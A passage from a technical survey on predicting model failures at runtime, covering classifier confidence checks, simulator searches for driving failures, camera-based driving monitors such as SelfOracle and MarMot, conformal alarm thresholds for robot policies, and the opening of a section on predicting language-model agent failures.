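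CANARY is therefore a safe addition to softmax, but the gains are small. Among the three networks with detailed results, the average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for the network where softmax worked best, and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the one where it worked worst. If the scores follow bell curves and the false-alarm rate is 20%, the larger gain would reduce the miss rate from about 30% to 28.5%. CANARY also cannot detect a confident error if the image's features look typical of the wrong class.

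### Consistency under small changes

If rotating an image by two degrees changes the label a classifier gives it, the label seems unreliable. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is high if most of these changes leave the label the same and the classifier's confidence varies little.

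On unaltered test sets, the score ranked errors less well than softmax in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with most of their weights frozen, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Kalita and Singh explain this with the margin γ, which is the largest logit minus the second largest. A change to the image can flip the label only if it moves the winning logit and a rival's logit by at least γ in total. If Δ is the list of changes in all the logits and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, these two movements add up to at most √2‖Δ‖. A flip therefore requires

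γ ≤ √2‖Δ‖.

The classifier's ordinary output already contains γ. Consistency can add information only if the logits move differently for errors than for correct answers among images with the same output. Kalita and Singh found that, among images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

Consistency helped when the confidence itself had become unreliable. Under four kinds of added noise, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring a noisy picture removes some of the noise, so if the label then changes, the noise probably determined the original label. However, a predictor that combined consistency with confidence gained little from consistency unless it had labelled examples of similar noise. When it learned only from other kinds of corruption, consistency added just 0.002.

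The score also helped detect adversarial attacks, which make the classifier very confident in a wrong label. For small attacks, it separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax got 0.37, which is worse than guessing. An attacker who knew about the check could reduce the score's AUROC to 0.09 with a somewhat larger attack, but then only 6% of attacks changed the label, down from 98%.

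Averaging the predictions over altered copies of an image worked better than measuring how much those predictions disagree. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the averaged confidence had an AUROC of 0.939 on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.920 for ordinary softmax. In another group of 13 networks, the averaged confidence and ordinary softmax had equal AUROCs.

Kalita and Singh also used the inequality to obtain a statistical guarantee. They measured the largest value of √2‖Δ‖ over the six changes for each of 1,000 unlabelled images. They then used conformal calibration to choose a threshold that a new image's value exceeds with probability at most 5%, and certified every image whose margin was above the threshold. The probability that an image is certified and its label then changes is therefore at most 5%. On average, the method certified 23% of images, and the classifier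 was right on 98.9% of these, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The guarantee covers only whether the label stays the same, so a certified label can still be wrong.

### From a ranking to an alarm

*ShiftGuard* uses 1,000 separate labelled images to set an alarm threshold and limit the misses at that threshold, which an AUROC does not do. The study fixed 315 candidate rules in advance and used the exact binomial bound to limit the error rate among the images each rule accepted. It divided the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound among all 315 rules. It then chose the rule that accepted the most images while keeping the error rate among accepted images below 5%.

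With entropy, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are, the chosen rule accepted 84.8% of the 10,000 test images. Only 2.05% of the accepted images were wrong, well within the certified limit. But these figures imply that the rule accepted about 174 of the classifier's 708 errors, a miss rate of about 25%. The false-alarm rate was about 11%.

The calibration set contained only 81 errors, too few to bound the miss rate tightly. If a threshold fixed in advance missed 20 of them, the upper bound would be 34% at 95% confidence.

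A ranking also does not show where a model fails. In one of Kalita and Singh's experiments, a network sorted retinal scans into four groups and was right on 62.9% of 1,000 test scans, 250 from each group. It recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, which are deposits under the retina, so these scans account for about 220 of its 371 errors. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen. The network's wrong labels for these scans were as stable under small changes as its other labels, so checking consistency would not have singled them out. To find this problem, a developer would have to break the errors down by disease.

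## Simulator studies of failure maps and driving misbehaviour

A benchmark has a fixed set of photographs, so developers who suspect that a classifier fails in fog can test it only on the foggy ones it contains. In a driving simulator, they can set the density of the fog and cause as many crashes as they need. If a failure map marks a region as dangerous, they can run new tests there and count the failures. The main limit is computing time. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) needed about five minutes for each simulated drive and more than 1,800 hours for one set of experiments.

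### Searching for the edge of the failure region

Sharifi and colleagues studied Pylot, an open-source self-driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Pylot uses a neural network to detect obstacles in camera images, and the network's errors matter only in some situations. For example, a car that mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian will still stop. The team therefore looked for combinations of driving scenario and detector output that bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

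The search used made-up detector output instead of mapping the actual detector's failures. This output contained at most two obstacles per drive, each described by 11 numbers, such as its type and its position in the image. Another seven numbers described the scenario, including the road, the weather and the density of pedestrians, so the map has 29 dimensions. Because the map does not refer to a particular detector, developers can retrain the detector without redoing the map, but they would have to redo it if they changed the software that plans the car's path.

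Pedestrians in CARLA move at random, so two similar drives can end differently. The team therefore called a region unsafe if more than 10% of its points lead to a violation. To judge how close a point is to the edge of such a region, the method takes all the runs within a fixed distance of the point and computes a confidence interval for their share of violations. The point's score is the gap between 10% and the farther end of the interval, divided by 0.9 so that it cannot exceed 1. A low score therefore requires many nearby runs and a share of violations near 10%.

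The search works as follows:

1. Create one population of random scenarios and another of random detector outputs.
2. Pair each scenario with several detector outputs, and each output with several scenarios. Simulate the new pairs.
3. Update the scores of all pairs simulated so far. Give each scenario and each output the best score of any pair it belongs to.
4. Keep the best member of each population and a few random ones that differ from it. Produce new members by recombining and altering the better ones, then return to step 2.

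After about 1,300 simulations, the method returns the pairs that score below a chosen limit, leaving out near-duplicates. The team compared it with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves whole pairs in a single population. The table gives the average number of distinct points each method found over ten repeats.

| Limit on the score | Range the interval must stay within | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Two populations |
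|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1–10.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 7.3–12.7% | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.5–14.5% | 0 | 37 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 1–19% | 0.5 | 67 | 167 |
| 0.20 | 0–28% | 19 | 94 | 315 |

Two populations found far more of the edge than one when the limits were looser. No method could have found anything under the strictest limit, because a 95% confidence interval that narrow takes about 4,300 runs in one neighbourhood, more than three times the whole budget. Even a limit of 0.10 takes about 43 runs close together. Random search spreads its runs over 29 dimensions, so it would score badly even if many runs were near the edge.

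The intervals also treat the runs in a neighbourhood as independent random draws, but the search chose them using earlier results. The true share of violations around a reported point could therefore lie well outside its interval. Engineers could check this by simulating new random points around the reported one. For one such point, 43 new runs would take less than four hours.

### Inferring failure rules

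Points in 29 dimensions are hard to interpret. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) instead builds maps from rules. According to one rule for an aircraft autopilot, the aircraft will not reach the desired altitude in time if its nose points steeply down and the throttle is nearly closed for the first 300 seconds. The rules are meant to identify failures caused by unreasonable inputs rather than by a fault in the system.

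The 16 test subjects were 15 requirements on five control-system models from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, and one requirement on software that prioritises network traffic. None of these systems is a learned model. But the method needs only numeric inputs and a score for each run that is negative if the run fails and zero or more otherwise, so it could also be used on systems with learned components.

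To save simulations, it uses surrogates, which are cheap models that predict the score:

1. Run a set of random tests. Use SMOTE to propose more tests near the rarer outcome and run those too, so that every label is real.
2. Train seven kinds of surrogate on 80% of the runs. Keep the one with the smallest average error on the other 20%.
3. Draw a new random input and predict its score. If the prediction is further from zero than the surrogate's average error, accept the predicted label. Otherwise, run the system and retrain the surrogates.
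4. When the budget runs out, train a rule learner on all the labelled inputs.

If the average error is 2, a predicted score of 8 counts as a success without a simulator run, while a score of −1 requires one. Jodat and colleagues call the prediction plus or minus this error a confidence interval, but it has no stated confidence level, and individual errors can easily exceed the average. Even so, in the 12 subjects where they checked the labels, only 1.4% were wrong on average.

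They then tested the rules on new random inputs, and those from the surrogate method were right 83% of the time on average. The other methods in the table ran the system on every input they used. Two of them sampled new inputs near the estimated edge of the failure region.

| Source of the new training inputs | Precision | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 57% | 83% |
| Near the edge, estimated by a regression tree | 64% | 85% |
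| Near the edge, estimated by logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Random, with surrogate labels | 72% | 88% |

The best rules missed 12% of failures, and 28% of their alarms were false. For the autopilot and the network software, the team picked out the rules that had no exceptions in the data. A network engineer confirmed all seven of these rules for the network software, including one the engineer could not have worked out from experience. That rule gives a limit on the combined traffic of three priority classes, and the source code later showed why the limit exists. For the autopilot, 47 of the 56 rules describe conditions in which, according to the real aircraft's handbook, the requirement cannot be expected to hold.

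A rule with no exceptions in the data still has no guarantee, because the learner chose it to fit that data. But a simulator can sample directly from the region the rule defines. If 299 new random runs from that region all fail, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the region's inputs lead to failure. These runs would take about two and a half hours for an autopilot rule and 22 hours for a network rule. The number of runs does not depend on the number of input dimensions.

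### How a search changes the sample

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car to brake for an obstacle on a road with a patch of varying friction. Random testing took an average of 30,298 runs to find each of ten failures. Sampling from a mixture of bell curves fitted to earlier failures took six. (A predictor trained on the controller's earlier failures took 24, though its usefulness varied considerably with how training had gone.)

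About one run in six fails in the guided sample, compared with one in 30,000 under the original distribution. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of successes would have a precision of 95% on the guided sample and 0.3% under the original distribution. Correcting for the failure rate may not be enough, because the search also changes which successes are in the sample. Many of them will be near misses, which are more likely than ordinary drives to cause false alarms.

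A search that adapts to its results produces inputs that are neither independent nor drawn from the operating distribution, so the PAC and test-set bounds no longer apply. Engineers can still train a failure predictor on the failures the search finds, as long as they test the predictor on a separate random sample.

Importance sampling is another option if the search's probability of choosing each input is known. It is known when the search draws inputs from a mixture of Gaussians, but a genetic algorithm, which creates new inputs from old ones, usually has no convenient formula for it.

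Concentrating new inputs near the edge may not produce the best map. In Jodat and colleagues' comparison, the two methods that did this had lower precision and found fewer failures than the surrogate method, which kept drawing new inputs at random from the whole range.

### SelfOracle

A failure map defined by simulator settings is hard to use as a runtime monitor, because a real car does not receive the density of the fog as a number. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor that uses only the images from the car's camera. It contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from images of normal driving and requires no examples of failure. It therefore tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images less well. The monitor's score is the average squared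 difference between the original and reconstructed pixels.

To set the alarm threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. The user chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the value that a score drawn from the fitted distribution exceeds with probability ε. For one fitted curve in the paper, the average score is 0.038, and the thresholds are about 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%. In use, the monitor averages several recent scores so that a single odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

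This method controls false alarms only in normal conditions, and only if the curve fits. Conformal calibration would not need the curve, but new scores would still have to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. Neither method limits the miss rate, because neither uses any failures.

The experiments used three networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. On three tracks, the team recorded 72 drives of two laps each, in normal conditions or with changing daylight, rain, snow or fog. The car failed if it hit something or left the road. To count as a detection, an alarm had to sound within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. These are the results for the autoencoder that detected the most failures at ε = 5%:

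| Chosen ε | Failures detected | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal conditions, but the detailed results give a false-alarm rate of 4.6% at the threshold that detects 77% of failures. An earlier method, DeepRoad, detected 33% of failures and raised false alarms on 9.7% of safe windows in changed conditions.

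SelfOracle performed only slightly worse when it had to raise the alarm about six seconds before a failure. Stocco and colleagues warn that the test design may partly explain this, because the simulated conditions changed gradually and continuously. An alarm that early may only have been a response to weather that was already bad.

These figures date from 2019 and describe networks that did little more than steer, but researchers still compare newer monitors with SelfOracle. *EvoEye* (2026) uses it as a baseline for monitors of complete driving systems. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors on a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. A version of SelfOracle flagged three of nine unsafe cases and raised 16 false alarms on 91 other cases. With so few unsafe cases, its true detection rate could be from about 7% to 70%. The other monitors that did not read the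 model's reasoning flagged zero to four of the nine.

### Faults that the images do not reveal

SelfOracle's score depends only on the camera image, so a well-trained driving network and a badly trained one get the same score on the same image. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) presents MarMot, which is designed to detect faults in the network as well as unusual conditions. MarMot alters each camera image and runs the driving network again on the result. Slightly darkening or blurring the image, adding noise or changing its contrast should leave the steering angle almost the same, and mirroring the image should reverse it. If the network steers 10 degrees left on the original and 4 degrees right on its mirror image, the score is 6.

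The team set each threshold 10% above the highest score in seven normal laps. If an eighth lap is exchangeable with those seven, the chance that it has the highest score of the eight is at most one in eight, and the 10% margin lowers the chance of a false alarm further by an unknown amount. But all seven laps came from the same circuit, so this reasoning does not apply to other circuits.

The researchers created faulty networks by changing the learning rate, adding noise to the training images, or giving some images random steering angles. They tested the monitors on a small rover that followed coloured tape around two indoor circuits, and on recordings from the simulator that Stocco and colleagues used. The table gives the share of failures detected by two versions of MarMot and by SelfOracle with its best autoencoder from the 2019 tests.

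| Setting | Cause of failure | MarMot, mirroring | MarMot, contrast | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, circuit 1 | Faulty network | 100% | 77% | 0% |
| Rover, circuit 2 | Faulty network | 100% | 77% | 0% |
| Rover, circuit 1 | Image filters | 35% | 6% | 9% |
| Rover, circuit 2 | Image filters | 65% | 4% | 10% |
| Rover, circuit 1 | Physical changes | 44% | 22% | 10% |
| Rover, circuit 2 | Physical changes | 56% | 33% | 10% |
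| Simulator | Faulty network | 43% | 88% | 79% |
| Simulator | Weather and darkness | 54% | 17% | 100% |

On the rover, mirroring detected all 60 failures of faulty networks, while SelfOracle detected none. If these failures were independent and typical, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 4.9%. But they came from only three kinds of deliberate fault, and other faults could behave differently. For example, a network that steers wrongly but perfectly symmetrically would pass the mirror test.

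SelfOracle did much better on faulty networks in the simulator, possibly because a badly steered car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the camera's view becomes unusual. An image-based monitor could then detect the effect of a fault without detecting the fault itself.

MarMot also raised alarms for harmless faults. Some faulty networks kept the rover on the track for a full lap, but mirroring still raised an alarm on 53% of these laps on the first circuit and 23% on the second. These recordings contained more than twice as many images as those of normal laps, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. The scores separated harmful from harmless faults perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 on both circuits, so a higher threshold would have avoided these false alarms. However, finding that threshold would have required examples of failures as well as normal laps.

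### From the simulator to real roads

In the simulator, SelfOracle was the best monitor for failures caused by changed conditions. On the rover, it detected only about a tenth of such failures, and MarMot's mirror test did far better. A team that had chosen a monitor from the simulator results would have chosen badly for the rover, although the comparison is imperfect because the driving networks and tracks also differed. In addition, the simulated weather was present from the start of each run, while the filters on the rover usually made it leave the track within about seven seconds.

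Whether a failure map carries over to the real world depends on what causes the failures. The autopilot rule about a lowered nose and a closed throttle follows from how aircraft climb, and the handbook agrees with it, as expected. In Sharifi and colleagues' experiments, the search supplied the obstacle detections, so unrealistic images could not affect the detections. The map still depends on how accurately CARLA simulates traffic and braking. A map of the fog densities at which a vision network fails is less likely to carry over, because it does so only if the network responds to simulated fog as it would to real fog.

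The choice of settings also limits every map. Sharifi and colleagues varied urban driving conditions for one driving system, so their results do not cover motorways or drives in which the detector reports three obstacles. Even within the chosen settings, most of the map is untested. If each of the 29 settings had two possible values, there would be 537 million combinations, and 1,300 simulations would cover one in about 413,000. An area with no recorded failures may be safe, or the search may never have tried it. Engineers need an assumption such as smoothness to predict results in untested areas, and the number of samples they need for this grows rapidly with the number of settings.

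In one experiment in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) used reinforcement learning to explore 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation that might make an image classifier fail. Their maps show where the model fails, where it works, and which combinations the search never visited, which they label uncertain. They also point out that a search may find that a car's object detector fails equally often in rain and snow, although only the failures in rain matter in a tropical city.

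Testers can check part of a map with real drives. Confirming that a region marked as safe has a failure rate of at most 1% again takes 299 runs without a failure, this time real drives chosen at random from those that occur in the region. The map does not reduce this number, but testers can use it to choose which regions to test first.

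## Robot policies with calibrated alarms

A monitor that scores a robot's run needs a threshold at which to raise the alarm. SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a curve to the scores of normal driving, while conformal calibration uses only the ranks of held-out scores. Several recent monitors for robot arms use conformal calibration to limit false alarms, but not missed failures.

### Setting a threshold from ranked scores

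Suppose a monitor has scored nine successful and nine failed runs that played no part in its training. These are the highest scores it gave during each run, in increasing order:

| Outcome | Highest score in each run |
|---|---|
| Success | 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52, 0.77 |
| Failure | 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.61, 0.68, 0.74, 0.80, 0.86, 0.93 |

To limit false alarms to 20%, an engineer sets the threshold at 0.52, the eighth-lowest of the nine successful runs' highest scores, and raises the alarm whenever a score exceeds it. Suppose the next successful run is exchangeable with these nine, meaning that all orderings of the ten runs are equally likely. Its highest score is then equally likely to have any rank from first (lowest) to tenth (highest). It exceeds 0.52 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/10.

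With M successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the score with rank (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If that rank is above M, no finite threshold guarantees that false-alarm rate. With ten runs, δ therefore cannot be below 1/11, or about 9%.

The threshold of 0.52 misses two of the nine failures, and the calibration does not limit how many it misses. If all nine failed runs had scored below 0.52, the guarantee on false alarms would still hold, but the monitor would miss every failure. Limiting misses requires held-out failures. To limit misses to 20%, the engineer sets the alarm to go off at or above 0.47, the second-lowest score among the failed runs. A new failed run exchangeable with the nine stays below 0.47 with probability 2/10. This threshold has no guarantee on false alarms.

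An alarm in the last second of a failed run also counts as a detection under the bound on misses. To exclude late alarms, the engineer has to rank the scores that the failed runs had reached by the last moment when an alarm would still have been useful.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A run with 50 steps has 50 chances of a false alarm. If each step had its own threshold with a 20% false alarm rate and the steps were independent, almost every successful run would trigger an alarm. Ranking runs by their highest score avoids this because each run contributes only one number. But if scores normally rise towards the end of a run, a constant threshold has to be high enough for the end, so an early score that is unusually high for that stage may not trigger an alarm.

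Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant with a curve:

1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ(t) at each time t and a scale s(t) for how much scores usually vary at that time.
3. For each run in the second group, find its largest distance from the mean at any time, in units of s(t).
4. Rank these distances, choose one of them, k, by the same rule as before, and set the threshold at μ(t) + k × s(t).

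Each run in the second group again contributes one number, so the probability that a new successful run ever crosses the curve is at most δ. The first group doesn't count towards the ranking, so if ten runs are split evenly, the lowest false-alarm limit they can support is 1/6, about 17%.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 20% limit in the example applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible sets of nine calibration runs as well as over new runs, so the rate for a particular threshold can be higher. If the scores are continuous, a threshold's true false-alarm rate has a 44% chance of being above 20% and a 7% chance of being above 40%.

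A team that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 20% can use the highest score from 14 successful runs. The rate exceeds 20% only if all 14 runs scored below the level that 20% of successful runs exceed, which has probability 0.8^14, or 4.4%. Using the second-highest score requires 22 runs. The PAC-Bayes bounds of Farid and colleagues also hold with high probability over the training sample. With a large calibration set, the difference between this kind of guarantee and one that holds on average over calibration sets matters less. For 999 runs and a limit of 20%, the true rate is within 2.5 percentage points of the limit about 95% of the time.

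### Learning from a robot's internal features

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One such model can attempt many tasks, so collecting failures for each new one would be impractical. The monitor is a small neural network that receives the model's internal features just before the model converts them into actions. It learns from successful and failed runs of some tasks, then gives a failure score at every step of any task. Each score takes less than a millisecond to compute.

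The team held back some tasks to test the monitor on unseen ones. The table gives results for the simpler of the monitor's two versions, averaged over several random choices of unseen tasks.

| Robot policy | Tasks (unseen) | Runs | Failed runs (approx.) | AUROC, seen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 10 (3) | 500 | 230 | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 10 (3) | 500 | 200 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
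| π0, simulated | 10 (3) | 500 | 74 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0, second simulator | 8 (2) | 800 | 300 | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 13 (3) | 780 | 390 | 0.868 | 0.642 |

In the first simulator, successful runs end early, so a monitor could detect failures from elapsed time alone. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

On the real arm, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 20% false-alarm rate the monitor would miss about 23% of failures on seen tasks and about 63% on unseen ones. A simpler method, which compares the distances from the current features to stored successes and failures, did nearly as well on unseen tasks, with an AUROC of 0.603.

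The team set its thresholds by applying functional conformal prediction to successful runs of seen tasks, so the guarantee covers only false alarms. It also had some failed runs of those tasks that it had not used to train the monitor, and could have used them to bound the rate of missed failures on seen tasks.

The guarantee also does not establish how likely an alarm is to be correct. Gu and colleagues write that an alarm indicates failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α", where α is the permitted false-alarm rate, but the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the robot fails.

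On unseen tasks, the monitor exceeded even the limit on false alarms in three of the five settings in the table and stayed close to it in the other two. Gu and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to the difference between the calibration and test tasks.

To measure how early the alarms came, people watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in. With the allowed false-alarm rate set at 15%, the monitor often raised the alarm before that moment. For π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first step. The robot has barely moved by then, so these alarms probably reflect a difficult task or starting position more than a mistake the robot is making.

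### Monitoring without failed runs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, the monitor that did worse than a clock on the PushT task. FIPER learns only from successful runs and combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, and the second measures how scattered the robot's plans are when the policy generates many of them for the same observation. The second score is low when the plans form tight clusters, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right, and high when they point in all directions.

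FIPER sums each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Therefore, if each threshold alone limits the false alarm rate to δ, the combination does too. Römer and colleagues state that they have no corresponding result for missed failures, which would require failure data.

The FIPER experiments covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, and included runs with changes such as different block sizes. The last column gives the average time of correct alarms as a share of the time limit.

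| Task | Calibration runs | Test runs | Failed test runs (approx.) | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 50 | 400 | 140 | 0.66 | 32% |
| Stacking blocks | 50 | 800 | 460 | 0.73 | 28% |
| PushT | 50 | 300 | 200 | 0.71 | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.85 | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 10 | 20 | 7 | 0.96 | 27% |

The two real tasks have the best results but very few failures. The alarm times also look earlier than they are because they are given as a percentage of the time limit, and runs can end well before the limit. In the chair-pushing task, 27% of the time limit is about six steps, and the average run lasts only eight.

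These results use a threshold that treats each time step separately, which the proof does not cover. Römer and colleagues also tried the two kinds of threshold that it does cover:

| Threshold | Covered by the proof | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 41% | 13% | 45% |
| Functional conformal curve | Yes | 28% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate for each step | No | 9% | 35% | 30% |

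The permitted false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%, so all three thresholds exceeded the average limit. This doesn't contradict the proof, because many test runs took place under changed conditions. The team also used the same successful runs for training and calibration, while the proof requires separate ones. For the real tasks, ten calibration runs are too few for any limit below 9%.

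### Calibrating for changed conditions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make Gu and colleagues' monitor more reliable by changing its data. They added distracting objects or clutter to the scene, reworded the instructions, and ran the robot again. They included these runs in both training and calibration, then tested the monitor under further changes, such as new objects and different lighting.

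The F1 score, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, rose in all four settings. On a real robot arm, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0. But flagging every run would have scored 0.77 for π0-FAST and 0.73 for π0, so the improved monitor still did worse than that for π0. In simulation, changing both the images and the instructions helped more than changing either alone.

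The thresholds still come from successful runs. π0 on the real arm had 23 such runs, nine of them under changed conditions. A threshold calibrated on such a mixture limits the false-alarm rate only for the mixture as a whole. If changed conditions make up 40% of the mixture, the rate under those conditions could be 2.5 times the limit. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change arbitrarily.

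### Finding when a failure begins

During training, Gu and colleagues label every step of a failed run as a failure, although the robot may have worked normally for most of it. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead marks the step where the robot first clearly departs from its task. To reduce the labeling work, it first trains the monitor on rough signs of trouble in the robot's actions, such as plans that contradict the previous ones or movements that are unusually small or large. It then labels individual steps only in the runs about which the monitor is most uncertain.

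Ma and colleagues trained the monitors on three simulated tasks and tested them on seven others, using the better of two versions of each monitor. For π0, the new monitor predicted whether a run on an unseen task would fail with an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.677 for the monitor of Gu and colleagues. The new monitor also did better for π0-FAST (0.826 versus 0.734), but slightly worse for OpenVLA (0.561 versus 0.572). Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is harder because it plans only one action at a time, so consecutive plans never overlap and cannot contradict each other.

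The monitor needed the labelled steps as well as the rough signs. For π0 on unseen tasks, a monitor trained only on the rough signs had an AUROC of at most 0.354, which is worse than guessing.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* shows how to find the start of a failure without labelling any steps. Training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in successful runs. It also finds the sharpest rise in each failed run's score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The table compares this monitor's balanced accuracy with that of Gu and colleagues' monitor, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%.

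| Robot policy and tasks | Gu and colleagues, seen | Gu and colleagues, unseen | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.834 |
| π0, simulated | 0.870 | 0.801 | 0.885 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, second simulator | 0.788 | 0.641 | 0.856 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.966 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 0.784 | 0.878 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

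Hide-and-Seek was more accurate on unseen tasks in all five settings, but its accuracy still fell considerably in the second simulator. Hide-and-Seek and the monitor from Ma and colleagues both set their thresholds from successful runs, so neither provides a bound on missed failures, even where detection improved in these tests.

### A bound on misses and a way to recover

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) calibrate a runtime monitor on failures. They consider robots, such as drones, that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. A fault occurs when the estimate is off by more than a chosen tolerance. At each step, the monitor receives an anomaly score, which can come from any out-of-distribution detector.

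For each calibration run with a fault, the engineers record the anomaly score at the moment of the first fault. During operation, the monitor raises the alarm unless nearly all of these recorded scores are higher than the current one. If there are n recorded faults, the probability that a run with a fault reaches its first one without an alarm at or before that moment is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

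Here δ is a number the engineers choose, and TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, in calibration and in operation, of the robot's true state, its estimated state and the anomaly score at the first fault. With 99 recorded faults and δ = 4%, the bound is 5% if the distributions are the same and 15% if TV is 0.1. A 5% bound requires at least 20 recorded faults even if the distributions are the same, because with fewer the monitor would have to raise the alarm all the time.

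The formula shows how a shift weakens the guarantee, but engineers usually cannot calculate TV. A change in the weather can increase it, and so can the monitor, because its alarms interrupt some runs before a fault occurs. Sinha and colleagues prove that TV is zero if the environments come from the same distribution as before and the engineers collect the calibration data using the same controller, with a monitor that knows the robot's true state and triggers the recovery at the first fault.

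The bound does not limit false alarms. Their number depends on how well the anomaly score tracks errors in the position estimate.

An alarm helps only if the robot can still reach safety. At every step, the controller plans a normal route and a backup route that ends in a safe state, such as having landed in a field. The backup must work without the camera, despite wind and any position error within the tolerance. Both plans start with the same action, so if the alarm comes at the next step, the robot can follow the rest of the backup. If a backup exists at the start, the robot stays safe whenever the alarm comes no later than the first fault, so it stays safe throughout the run with probability at least one minus the bound on misses.

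If the tolerance is large, the controller has to allow for large position errors and drive or fly more cautiously, but if it is small, more errors count as faults and the robot abandons its task more often.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land. The controller slowed the drone and let it cross only once it had found a backup route to the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a backup only after the camera failed, had to land in the road. These drone simulations used a perfect monitor, so they test the recovery but not the calibration.

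Sinha and colleagues tested the full system in a realistic simulator of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. Without the monitor and recovery, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs in which it started to rain. They report that their method kept the aircraft safe with few false alarms, and that calibration took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the vision network.

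## Predicting wrong answers and failed runs of language models

A failure predictor for a language model can use the prompt, the model's internal activations, its stated confidence, or several of its answers to the same question. If the model is an agent, which carries out a task by running commands and reading the results, the predictor can also monitor the run in progress. Researchers mostly test these predictors offline, on recorded answers and runs. Many report a high AUROC, but for agents this often comes more from recognizing hard tasks than from detecting runs that are going wrong.

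### Before the model answers

Some tasks are hard for most models, so many failures can be predicted from the task description alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) cites a predictor for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. Before any agent had started, the predictor forecast success with an AUROC of 0.841, or 0.786 when it used only the problem statement.

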